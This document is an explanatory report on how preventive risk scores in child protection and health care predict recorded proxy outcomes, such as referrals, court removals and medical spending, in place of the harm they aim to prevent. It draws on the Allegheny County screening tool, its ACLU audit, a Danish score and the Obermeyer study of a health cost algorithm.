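# Proxy Outcomes in Preventive Public Risk Scores: When the Predicted Label Is Not the Harm

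## What a preventive risk score predicts and what it is meant to prevent

A preventive risk score ranks people or households by predicted risk so that a public agency can act before harm occurs. Child protection agencies use such scores to decide which hotline calls to investigate, and health systems use them to pick patients for extra care. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in Los Angeles County have used records from several public services to predict who will become homeless, so that outreach workers can offer cash beforehand. The intended harm is the event a programme exists to prevent, such as child abuse, serious illness or the loss of a home, whether or not anyone records it.

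Agencies hold court orders, medical bills and eviction filings, but seldom a record of the harm a score is meant to prevent. A developer therefore picks a recorded outcome, called the label, for the model to predict. A label that stands in for the intended harm is a proxy outcome. So is a recorded outcome that an evaluator uses in place of the harm to judge how well a score works. Liu and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the substitution. Nobody can directly observe some harms, such as true criminal behaviour. Other harms could be measured, for example through a detailed assessment of every patient's health, but practical barriers prevent anyone from collecting the data. Hospitals store much of their data because insurers need it for billing.

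### From past records to an action

To build a risk score for a county's hotline for suspected child maltreatment, a developer gathers several years of old calls and records what the agency knew at the time of each one, such as the children's ages and any earlier calls about the family. The developer then attaches a label to each call, such as whether a court later removed the child from home. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, developers trained a screening tool on later referrals and removals. The developer fits a model that combines the recorded facts to predict the label as accurately as possible in the old calls. For a new call, the model estimates P(label | x), the probability of the label given the facts x known about that call, and the agency can sort its calls by that estimate.

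The agency needs a cut-off to turn the ranking into action. The cut-off may depend on capacity, so that if a programme has 500 places, the people with the 500 highest scores get them. It may also depend on weighing the benefits of acting against the drawbacks. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a diabetes example in which patients typically gain from a screening test once their risk passes 1.5%, so the cut-off is 1.5% however many people are above it. Only the order of the scores matters for a capacity cut-off, but their level also matters when the cut-off is based on benefits and drawbacks.

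In most programmes, a staff member makes the final decision and can override the score. An agency without a score must still prioritise, either by fixed eligibility categories or by staff judgement, and staff are also limited to the information they receive. A flawed label is therefore a reason to examine a score closely, but it does not by itself show that the agency would do better without one.

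### How a harm becomes a record

Suppose a parent repeatedly injures a child. The injury becomes a label only if someone notices it, someone reports it, an agency decides the report has substance, and a clerk or computer system enters that decision in the file the developer later draws from.

Maltreatment is hard to notice because it mostly happens out of sight, the youngest victims cannot speak, and older ones often stay silent. According to *Lessons learned from child sexual abuse research*, Finkelhor's review of studies of sexual abuse found that only about half of victims had told anyone. Shame, self-blame, pressure to keep the secret and fear of what would follow discourage victims from telling anyone.

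Reporting depends on who is around the child. In the United States, professionals made over 70% of the reports that agencies accepted in 2023, and police and school staff made more than half of those, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*. A toddler who doesn't attend nursery and whose family has no dealings with the police has fewer people nearby who would make a report. Reporting also depends on the law. Texas and Arkansas banned anonymous reports shortly before the 2024 federal fiscal year, and referrals then fell from 249,283 to 233,112 in Texas and from 63,732 to 57,371 in Arkansas. These figures come from *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a critical commentary on the federal statistics by Child Welfare Monitor, a blog that favours stronger child protection. They do not prove that the bans caused the drop, but it seems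 very unlikely that maltreatment in Arkansas fell by a tenth within a year.

The agency then makes two decisions. Hotline staff first decide whether to screen a report in, which sends it to an investigation or a milder assessment called alternative response, or screen it out, which closes it. US agencies received about 4.365 million referrals in fiscal 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017. Investigators then decide whether the evidence supports the allegation, and in 2024 they confirmed 532,228 children as victims. Alternative response produces no finding, so children in those cases cannot appear in that count. Legislators can also change what is required to confirm an allegation. Texas now requires "blatant disregard" by the parent, plus harm or immediate danger, before an investigator can confirm neglect, and New York has raised its standard of evidence.

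Even the last step, data entry, can fail. Pennsylvania handles less serious neglect in a separate stream, whose reports never reach the federal database. That stream received 176,496 reports in 2024, compared with 41,070 in the main one. Such rules help explain why New Jersey counts 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine counts 15.4. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire (2026) warn that state rates cannot be compared directly because statutes and investigations differ.

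A child who has suffered no maltreatment can also acquire a record of it, because a neighbour misreads a bruise or an investigator believes a false allegation. Two numbers summarise the whole chain. The detection rate, d, is the share of people who suffer the harm for whom the label is present. The false-recording rate, f, is the share of people who do not suffer the harm for whom the label is present.

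A developer who picks a label from a later stage in the chain lowers both rates, because each stage keeps only some of the cases from the stage before. A referral catches more of the harmed children than a confirmed finding does, but also many more of the unharmed. The evidence that confirmation makes the label more accurate is weak. *Quantifying sources of bias in longitudinal data linkage studies* cites several studies in which children with unconfirmed reports later had health outcomes about as bad as those of children with confirmed ones, and public health researchers have begun to count every report for this reason.

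*Research Review*, a survey of how researchers measure maltreatment, reports that "only a small minority" of children who experience it come to professional attention. *Establishing the international prevalence of self-reported child maltreatment* notes that the cases that do surface are probably the more serious ones. If a score is meant to prevent severe injury rather than all maltreatment, official records therefore probably capture a larger share of the intended harm than the overall detection rate suggests.

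### The arithmetic of a label

The chain reduces to one line:

P(label | x) = P(harm | x) · d(x) + (1 − P(harm | x)) · f(x)

The first term counts people who suffer the harm and get the label, and the second counts those who get the label without the harm. Both rates, d(x) and f(x), can differ from one kind of case to another. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the same expression for any yes-or-no label that contains errors, and *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) applies it to proxy outcomes in decision support.

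Suppose first that d and f are the same for everyone. The formula can then be rearranged as P(label | x) = f + (d − f) · P(harm | x), which is linear in the probability of harm. If d exceeds f, people with a higher risk of harm also have a higher risk of the label. If d equals f, the label carries no information about the harm, and if d is smaller than f, the ranking is reversed. The best argument for proxy outcomes, and a good one, is therefore that an agency that misses most of the harm can still rank people correctly, provided that it misses the same share everywhere.

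Suppose that doctors have diagnosed 70% of people with diabetes in every group and have never diagnosed anyone wrongly. A score that predicts diagnosis will then understate the risk of having diabetes. Someone with a true risk of 2% will get a score of 1.4%, fall below the 1.5% cut-off and miss a worthwhile test.

In the next example, the rates differ between the groups. In Group A, 10% of households suffer the harm, d is 0.8 and f is 0.02. In Group B, 15% suffer it, d is 0.4 and f is 0.01. With 10,000 households in each group, the numbers are as follows.

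| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households that suffer the harm | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Harmed households with the label | 800 | 600 |
| Unharmed households with the label | 180 | 85 |
| All households with the label | 980 | 685 |
| Label rate | 9.8% | 6.85% |

A model that predicts the label correctly ranks Group A higher, although the harm is less common there. If an agency that could visit 10,000 households followed the score, it would visit Group A and reach 1,000 households that suffer the harm, compared with 1,500 if it visited Group B. The ranking is wrong because the harm is twice as likely to be detected in Group A but only one and a half times as common in Group B. False recordings have little effect on it. Group B would rank higher if its detection rate rose above about 60%.

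The thirteenfold difference between Maine and New Jersey is a poor guide to how realistic such gaps are, since a score that a county trains on its own records compares families under the same statute. Within a county, families still differ in how likely they are to be noticed. Official data are especially likely to miss maltreatment in middle- and upper-income families, according to *Establishing the international prevalence of self-reported child maltreatment*, perhaps because agencies intervene less readily there. The gap has been measured in health care, where Guerdan and colleagues re-examined data behind a widely used score that predicted spending in place of medical need. Across all patients, 62% of those with high need had high spending, as did 37% of those without. Among patients already enrolled in an extra-care programme, the figures were 87% and 64%, as one would expect if closer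 supervision leads to more spending.

Menon and colleagues prove that the ranking can stay correct when d and f vary, provided the error rates depend only on the underlying risk, are highest for borderline cases and meet one further condition on the gap between them. Without some condition of this kind, a correct ranking is not guaranteed. The conditions fit a person labelling blurry photographs, who errs most on the hardest ones. They fit public records less well, because two families with the same risk can differ greatly in how many teachers, nurses and police officers see them.

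Label bias is a gap between label and harm that differs systematically between groups or kinds of case, as it does between Groups A and B. Some researchers use the term for any error in the recorded outcome. The narrower sense is more useful here because a uniform gap does not change the ranking.

### AUC and calibration

Developers usually report a score's AUC and calibration. The AUC is the chance that a random case with the label scores higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted frequencies match observed ones, overall or within a group. For example, about one in ten cases with a score of 10% should turn out to have the label.

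Suppose the model gives every household in Group A a score of 9.8% and every household in Group B a score of 6.85%. These scores are perfectly calibrated to the label in both groups. Counting ties as half, their AUC is 0.55 against the label, slightly better than guessing, but 0.44 against the harm, which is worse than guessing. Adding data that distinguishes households within each group could greatly raise the AUC against the label and still leave the two groups in the wrong order. Even a score that predicted the label perfectly, with an AUC of 1, would classify 900 of the 1,500 harmed households in Group B as safe.

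Both checks use only the score and the label, so they give the same result for any combination of harm, detection and false recording that produces the same label rates. Group B would have a label rate of 6.85% if 15% of households suffered the harm and the agency detected 40% of them. It would have the same rate if only 6.2% suffered the harm and the agency recorded it as reliably as in Group A, and in that case the model's ranking would be right. The two cases cannot be distinguished by collecting more data of the same kind. The probability of harm is (P(label | x) − f) / (d − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-recording rate, so calculating it requires values of d and f from another source.

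A model trained on diagnoses may be well calibrated to diagnoses and still underestimate disease in groups that see doctors less often. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested this with a US health survey that gave everyone a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. They compared the scores of a model trained on diagnoses with a label that also used the blood tests. The scores were too low in every group, and the shortfall was greatest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The model included race and ethnicity, so omitting them did not cause the shortfall.

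Adding a feature that helps a model predict its label can make the model worse at predicting the harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider a model that predicts arrest as a proxy for crime. If two people have equal arrest records and one lives in a heavily policed district, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up a given record there. Adding the district to the model improves its predictions of arrest, because the police will go on arresting more people there, so a developer who selects features by AUC against the label will keep it. But it may worsen predictions of offending, because the model now gives the higher score to the person who has probably offended less. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of models, a feature has this effect if, with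 the other features held fixed, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. If the label's errors are pure noise, extra information improves predictions of both. Their evidence on crime relies on simulated offending because true offending is not observed, which also makes the rule hard for developers to apply.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, draws the general conclusion that a model can pass an evaluation against its training proxy and still predict the wrong thing. She notes that critics have asked whether child welfare screening models simply flag the families who deal with social services most. A model could have a high AUC whether or not it does this.

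### Three errors that need different remedies

The problem so far has been that the label records something other than the harm, such as medical spending instead of illness. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims and, as Coston recounts, used as its proxy whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which groups honest mistakes with fraud. The remedy is better measurement, or at least outside evidence about d and f.

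Even when a label records the harm accurately, it can also reflect past decisions. If an agency screens in a family, help arrives, and nothing bad happens, the family looks safe in the data. The hotline worker needs to know the risk if the agency closes the case, but the records mix that risk with the effects of earlier help. This problem, known as decision dependence, is easy to overlook. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 AI models to write the code for a hotline score without hinting at the problem. None of the child-welfare answers from the six older models addressed it, compared with 23% of those from the five newer models.

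Finally, an agency may rank people by risk when it wants to do the most good. Suppose a visit would cut one family's risk from 40% to 38% and another's from 20% to 10%. The first family has the higher score, but visiting the second prevents five times as much harm. Liu and colleagues describe a US programme that sent unemployed people to job services according to how long a model expected them to claim benefits. The model predicted better than earlier ones, yet the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Ranking by risk can still be reasonable, because many people think those in the greatest danger should be helped first, and because risk is much easier to estimate than benefit. If the help works very well for nearly everyone, as a large cash grant might against homelessness, ranking by risk may differ little from ranking by benefit.

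A perfect record of harm would eliminate errors in the label, but it would not correct for the effects of past treatment. Guerdan and colleagues tested corrections for these two problems on partly simulated data from randomised trials in health care and employment. Models that corrected for only one of them remained considerably unreliable.

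## Child protection scores trained on referrals and removals

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a preventive risk score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since August 2016. It was the first of its kind in child protection, and its developers have since built similar tools for Los Angeles County and parts of Colorado. Allegheny County's unusually complete data warehouse links child welfare records to those of the jail, the juvenile probation office and public mental health services. When someone reports a family, the tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 based on the histories of the people named in the report. Staff weigh the score alongside what the caller has told them and decide whether to investigate.

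Staff can screen out most calls, but not the most serious ones. Pennsylvania requires an investigation within 24 hours of any report of abuse or severe neglect, and such reports made up 17% of the county's total in 2015. Between April 2010 and May 2016, staff screened out 52% of the other reports. The tool is therefore used for calls in which the allegation alone does not determine whether to investigate.

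### Four candidate labels

Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017), in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, explain how they chose what the tool should predict. They wanted to look two years ahead because staff were already concentrating on the immediate allegation. Ideally, they would have counted how many children came to harm among those the county had left alone after a call. No such data existed, since the county had investigated about half of the calls, so they had to choose among events that the county recorded.

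| Candidate label | Who or what produces it | How often it occurred in Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| Re-referral | Anyone who calls the hotline about the child again | 53% of screened-out and 45% of screened-in children within two years |
| Confirmed finding | The agency's investigator | No usable definition for most calls |
| Placement | Caseworkers who seek a removal and a judge who orders it | 5% of screened-out and 13% of screened-in children within two years |
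| Death or near-death from maltreatment | The injury, once officials attribute it to maltreatment | 21 children with an earlier call, in about five years |

Deaths and near-deaths are the outcomes closest to the harm these scores are meant to prevent, and they depend least on anyone's discretion. But only 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after a call about them, far too few to train a model. Staff had screened out the earlier call for ten of those children, so there was room to improve screening.

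A confirmed finding, also called substantiation, is a limited label because the county had no very meaningful definition of it for less serious reports, which make up most of the total. A call that the agency closes without investigating can also never lead to a confirmed finding.

Re-referral is the easiest label to collect, because it requires only another phone call. About ten screened-out children were reported again for every one whom a court later removed. Many of those reports may have been well founded, but their number also depends on who is watching the family and what the law requires them to report. Pennsylvania provided a small test of this in late 2014, when legislators widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse and changed the definition of maltreatment, and the volume of reports rose. For calls made in 2014, whose follow-up period extended past the change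 in the law, the re-referral model's AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.73 for all years. The placement model's AUC barely changed. This evidence is thin, because the AUC of a re-referral model without race fell only from 0.72 to 0.70, which is within the margin of error.

### Two labels and one number

The first version of the tool used two models. One estimated the probability that someone would report a child again within two years if staff screened the call out. The other estimated the probability that the child would be placed outside the home within two years if they screened it in. The reasoning was that staff should close cases that nobody will have to revisit and investigate the families with the most serious problems. The developers tested more than 800 variables on about 77,000 records, each describing one child in one call, and kept 112 of the variables.

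Staff saw only the highest score that any child in the call received from either model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a call about two children. The older scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the screen shows 15. A worker who saw that score could not tell whether it was for the risk that a court would remove a child or the risk that someone would report the family again.

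The county replaced this version in November 2018 with one that predicts placement alone. Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons for dropping re-referral. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute or another situation that generates frequent calls about the same issue. Black children are more over-represented among new referrals than at any later stage, so a model that predicts referrals gives them higher scores. Hotline staff were less likely to think that calls with high re-referral scores needed investigating. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the placement model.

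The hospital comparison is the strongest of these reasons because it is the only one based on evidence from outside the child protection system. The staff's reaction is the weakest, because the county had bought the tool to improve on their judgement, and a score that differed from it was not necessarily wrong.

The developers trained the new placement model only on calls that staff had screened in, which creates a separate problem for the calls they screened out. The model's AUC was 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children. Under current rules, the software selects an investigation by default if any child scores 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, but a supervisor can override it. An almost identical rule covered 24% of referrals when the second version was introduced.

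### The case for placement

Placement is the most drastic action a child protection agency can take. The developers argued in 2017 that it shows workers were worried enough about a child to remove the child from the home. A judge has usually had to agree. Placement is much rarer than another phone call, and the 2014 change in the law seems to have affected placements less than calls. If a court removes a child within two years of a call that staff closed, most people would want to know whether staff should have looked into that call.

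The model also predicts placement better than simpler methods. A rule that flags every call in which someone has had at least two referrals in the past year would flag 21% of calls. Courts placed 15% of the children in those calls within two years, compared with 27% of the children in the 21% of calls with the highest scores.

A 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a California study that compared a similar model with Structured Decision Making, a checklist that about two thirds of US states use in some form. The study compared the 7% of children rated most at risk under each method on more than one label.

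| Later outcome | Children picked by the model | Children picked by the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Confirmed finding | 33.0% | 12.8% |
| Three more referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |

The model's much better performance on the other two outcomes suggests that it learned more than the quirks of removal decisions. But all the outcomes are agency records, and a model that identified the families the agency deals with most often would do well on all three.

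The county also reports that, before it had the tool, staff screened in almost half of the calls that the tool scores as lowest-risk and screened out one in four of those it scores as highest-risk. These figures show that staff often disagreed with the placement model, but they are evidence of staff mistakes only to the extent that placement is a good measure of danger.

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a model of this kind might be "predicting the risk of institutionalized or system response" instead of the risk to the child. To address this, they compared the scores with injuries treated in hospital, which is the right kind of evidence however one interprets the results.

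### What else goes into a removal

Placement still has the weaknesses of referrals as a label, because nearly every placement starts with a referral. If nobody reports a family, investigators and judges never make their more careful decisions about it.

Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, someone had to visit the family before staff could screen out a report involving a child aged six or under. When the county introduced the tool, it lowered that age to three and added other grounds for a visit, such as a fourth referral in two years without an investigation. A four-year-old in the training data was therefore more likely to get a visit than a four-year-old in the same situation today. If visits uncover problems that lead to removals, the old rule partly produced the relation between age and placement that the model learned.

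Poverty can affect the scores in several ways. A family with money can sometimes solve a problem, such as unsafe housing or a lack of childcare, before it comes to an agency's attention. The inputs are also skewed, because the county holds records of people who use public mental health services but not of those who pay for a private therapist. The first version of the tool used public benefits records, and the second left them out only because the data format had changed. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) reports that an external audit of a national child alert system in Chile found that its variables measured poverty more directly than safety and that it led to excessive intervention in poor neighbourhoods. The ministry in charge rejected the findings.

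Racial bias is harder to assess. Erin Dalton, who has led the county's human services department, told StateScoop that the department's data contain biases, but that workers still make less biased decisions with the tools than with instinct or older checklists. Jason Baron, an economist at Duke University, said that the models leave out race and that he had not found them to increase racial disparities in placement. Both statements could be true even if courts remove Black children too readily. A model that leaves out race can still reproduce a racial gap in the label, because other inputs, such as jail records, are partly correlated with race.

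To find out whether a gap in placement is unjustified, a researcher has to compare children who are in equal danger at home. The obvious measure of danger is later maltreatment, which agencies learn about mainly through new reports and investigations, and these are also proxy outcomes. If Black families attract more reports for the same behaviour, their children will appear to be in more danger than they are, and the comparison will understate the unjustified part of the gap. Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to children whom a court removes, so the accuracy of any estimate of the unjustified part also depends on its assumptions about those children.

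### "Harm" on the website, removal in the model

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The department's 2024 research summary describes it more exactly, as the probability of "safety issues so significant that a judge will order" the child's removal within two years.

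Removal can be a poor indicator of harm, since courts never hear of some injured children and may remove others on mistaken evidence. A score of 20 means that the child's estimated probability of placement is in the top 5%, but a reader of the web page would expect it to mean that harm is very likely. Courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score.

The county could simply put the technical description on the web page, where it would be just as easy to understand.

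### The ACLU audit

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) is a detailed outside audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation of statisticians. The county gave the auditors anonymised records of calls from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, which were very close to the data used to develop the second version of the tool. The auditors also received the weights of several versions and three months of live data from early 2021. They focused on a slightly updated form of version 2.

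The auditors found that the developers calculated scores and reported accuracy for each child, but staff see one result for the whole call, determined by the highest-scoring child. In one of the auditors' examples, the call is about a five-year-old who scores 5. One sibling scores 10 and another, a 15-year-old, scores 18, so the software labels the family "high risk."

Taking the maximum raises the scores of large families. By design, about 15% of children score 18 or more. If the scores of three siblings were independent, the chance of at least one reaching 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings share parents and histories, so the real figure is lower, but the effect is still considerable. The auditors found that individual Black and non-Black children had similar score distributions, except at the very top and bottom. Under the household rule, however, the tool would have labelled 33%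 of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of others. Family size explained only part of this gap, since Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

The rule has a reasonable defence. The county requires staff to assess every child in a call, and the tool's developers say that the choice of which child to record as the victim is somewhat arbitrary. An average score could also hide the danger to one sibling. But if the county scores households this way, it should also judge the tool by how well it ranks households. When the auditors did so, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false alarms and larger racial differences than the developers had reported.

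The auditors also objected to inputs that a family can never change, such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail or whether anyone in the household has ever been on juvenile probation. A jail booking counts even if it did not lead to a conviction. The jail variable applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others, and the probation variable to 27% and 9%.

The auditors retrained the model without these permanent markers, and its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could drop them and predict placement almost as well. Dropping them would reduce the racial disparity only slightly. Among calls that named at least five people, the tool would have recommended an investigation for 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the markers, the gap was 15.6 points. Most of the disparity must come from other inputs, the household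 rule, or the pattern of past removals that the model was built to reproduce.

Their broadest objection is that the tool predicts what the agency will do. They ask how it can be called accurate when the "true" outcome is a decision that the same agency made and the tool may have influenced. The county replies that investigators and caseworkers never see the score. This keeps the score from directly influencing their decisions about removal, but a high score still makes an investigation more likely, and a removal normally requires one.

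The objection is sound, but it also limits the audit, as the auditors recognise. They measured errors against placement because they had no better measure, so they could not tell whether the score overstated, understated or matched the danger to children in the additional Black households. The audit established that choices about how to combine and display scores had large effects on who was flagged, and that the developers had not reported the tool's accuracy in the form staff use. Whether the tool worsened racial disparities in practice is a separate question, and the county cites several studies that found they narrowed after adoption.

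### A broader label in Denmark

Danish municipalities received 138,088 notifications of concern about children in 2019, and social workers must make an initial assessment of each within 24 hours. Inspired by Allegheny's tool, a research team built a score called Decision Support, which two municipalities tried on 208 cases in 2018 and 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained the score's formula and some of its documents through a freedom of information request for *Failing Our Youngest* (2024).

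The Danish developers did not use placement alone. They counted a child as maltreated if any of three things happened within 180 days of a notification:

- the authorities placed the child outside the home;
- they received a severe notification, meaning that someone had physically or sexually abused the child, that the child had committed a crime, or that a parent was misusing drugs or alcohol;
- the municipality began a preventive measure, a legal category that ranges from practical help and daycare to foster care.

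This label combines harm to a child, an offence by a child and help for a family. Hansen and colleagues point out that preventive measures include a place in a youth club, which is weak evidence of maltreatment. They also note that better-off parents can buy similar help privately, which leaves no record. Poorer municipalities started more preventive measures (rank correlation 0.48), but the correlation does not show why.

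The developers probably left many of the milder preventive measures out of the label, though the documents do not list which ones they included. The formula is a linear regression in which every input is measured from its average, so the constant, 0.1175, should be close to the share of training cases with the label, or about 12%. In 2015, municipalities received notifications about 56,541 children and provided preventive measures to 38,391. Some of these children were probably already receiving help, but if every measure had counted, the share should have been much higher than 12%. Without the milder measures, the label may have been less absurd than its written definition implies.

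Age had the largest weight of the nine inputs. Each year of age adds about 0.011 to the raw score. If a report of physical or sexual abuse also counts towards the number of recent notifications, as the auditors assume, it adds about 0.19, roughly the same as being 17 years older. The auditors entered invented cases and found that a newborn whose parents had a reported substance abuse problem scored 6 out of 10, while a 12-year-old with one minor notification, for example for skipping school, scored 7.

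Hansen and colleagues think the main cause is how children come to the authorities' attention. Both notifications and placements rise with age, so a low detection rate among the youngest children, who are also the least able to survive a mistake, would make them look safer than they are.

In one trial case that illustrates the danger, the tool gave a 1 to a two-year-old with suspected neglect whom a social worker had rated 9. The worker kept the original rating. In another case, a worker raised the rating of a 16-year-old reported for a crime from 4 to 8 after seeing the tool's 10. Overall, workers changed their rating in 21% of cases, so they took the tool into account without following it blindly.

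The auditors had no case data, so they could not check whether older children in the Danish system suffered more harm after a notification. They criticise the developers for using severe notifications both as inputs and as part of the label, but past reports are a normal way to predict future ones, as long as the report being assessed does not count as the outcome. Their objection to scoring older children as higher risk is much stronger, because the formula produces that pattern and it is hard to reconcile with how physically vulnerable a two-year-old is.

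An earlier version of the Danish model had an AUC of about 0.75, nearly the same as Allegheny's 0.76. A reader couldn't tell from these figures that one model was trained to predict removal from home and the other a mixture of removals, crimes and offers of help. A later Danish version reportedly reached 0.84, but its developers had paused further trials by 2024 after legal experts questioned whether testing it on real cases was lawful.

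### What official guidance asks about the label

The US government now encourages states to adopt such scores. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal child welfare agency, published a brief called *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* in March 2026. The brief's key points describe predictive models as more accurate, more consistent and less laborious than manual checklists. They do not specify which outcome a model should predict, or which outcome should be used to measure its accuracy.

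In May, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilot projects. Its call for applications, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), requires agencies to explain how they will validate and recalibrate a model and set risk thresholds. Reviewers can award 40 points for an applicant's experience and capacity and 10 for its evaluation plan. None of the scoring criteria covers what the model will predict or how that outcome relates to harm. An agency could meet them all with a model that predicts re-referral, the label that Allegheny County tried and dropped. The call's background section lists assessing "risk of re-referral" among the purposes of risk assessment.

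This omission is serious because the choice of label is hardest in the places about to make it. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists Texas and New Jersey among the ten recipients. Texas recently changed its rules on reporting and neglect, so a referral or a confirmed finding from a few years ago does not mean the same as one from today. New Jersey confirms so few victims per child that a model of confirmed findings would have relatively few cases to learn from.

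The most useful advice comes from the *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* (2026), published in June by the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity, a think tank that wants more states to use these models. It accepts repeat reports and foster care entry as possible labels because they occur often enough to measure. But it tells states to test a range of outcomes first, and then to check the model against serious injuries or deaths, which the model was not trained to predict. A randomised trial, *Better Together?* (2025), similarly judged a score's effects with an index of suspected maltreatment drawn from hospital records. A state the size of Texas should have many more deaths and near-deaths than Allegheny County, so it could check a model against them, which no single county has been able to do well.

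## Health scores trained on spending and hospital admissions

Child protection agencies have little except their own records to compare removals with, but hospitals hold blood tests and diagnoses as well as bills. A researcher can therefore check whether a score that predicts spending also finds the sickest patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) did this for a commercial preventive risk score used by health systems across the United States, and the audit became the standard example of label bias.

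Health systems use the score to choose patients for high-risk care management, in which dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments help people with complex illnesses avoid a crisis. These programmes cost too much to offer to everyone, so health systems try to predict which patients have the greatest needs, assuming that those patients will benefit most. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover about 200 million Americans a year.

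### The Obermeyer audit

The researchers obtained the scores of insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. For anyone above the 55th, it sent the patient's doctor information and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

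At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that a blood pressure gap of this size corresponds to a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the HbA1c gap to a 30% difference.

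They then simulated a correction by swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure shows how large the gap was, but a better model would probably not reach it. The simulation uses illness counts from the year the score is meant to predict, which nobody has in advance. It also moves up only Black patients, leaving equally sick White patients below the cut-off. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, 26.7% of its top group was Black.

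### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The score's label was a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The model predicted it from a year of insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race.

The score predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Comparing the score only with the costs it was trained to predict would have shown almost no racial difference.

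A score R is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

so that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. The equation nearly held for cost and failed for illness. This is possible because spending per illness differed. If a patient with 4.8 conditions costs the same as one with 3.8, the spending per condition is about a fifth lower (3.8 / 4.8 = 0.79).

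Across the whole sample, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses. Their spending was lower on inpatient surgery and specialists but higher on emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if they were getting treatment late. A developer could easily have missed this gap, because Black patients' average spending was higher, at $8,442 compared with $7,540. Their average was higher because they were much sicker, with 1.90 active illnesses compared with 1.20.

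Even insured patients may have trouble getting care because they lack transport or childcare, or cannot leave work. Their relationship with the doctor also affects the care they receive. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

Cost was still a reasonable label to try. Insurers record it for everyone, sicker people usually cost more, and one purpose of the programme was to save money. The manufacturer was also following industry practice. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used scores by how well they predicted cost. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management mainly prevents sudden deteriorations that lead to very expensive treatment, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A patient whose high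 costs come from planned treatment may gain little from care management.

### Three labels from the same records

To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and left out race. One predicted total cost, one predicted "avoidable" cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

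| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The racial make-up of the highest-scoring group varied far more than accuracy did, and its Black share was nearly twice as high under the chronic-conditions model as under the total-cost model. A developer who chose between these labels on accuracy alone could therefore greatly change who gets help without noticing.

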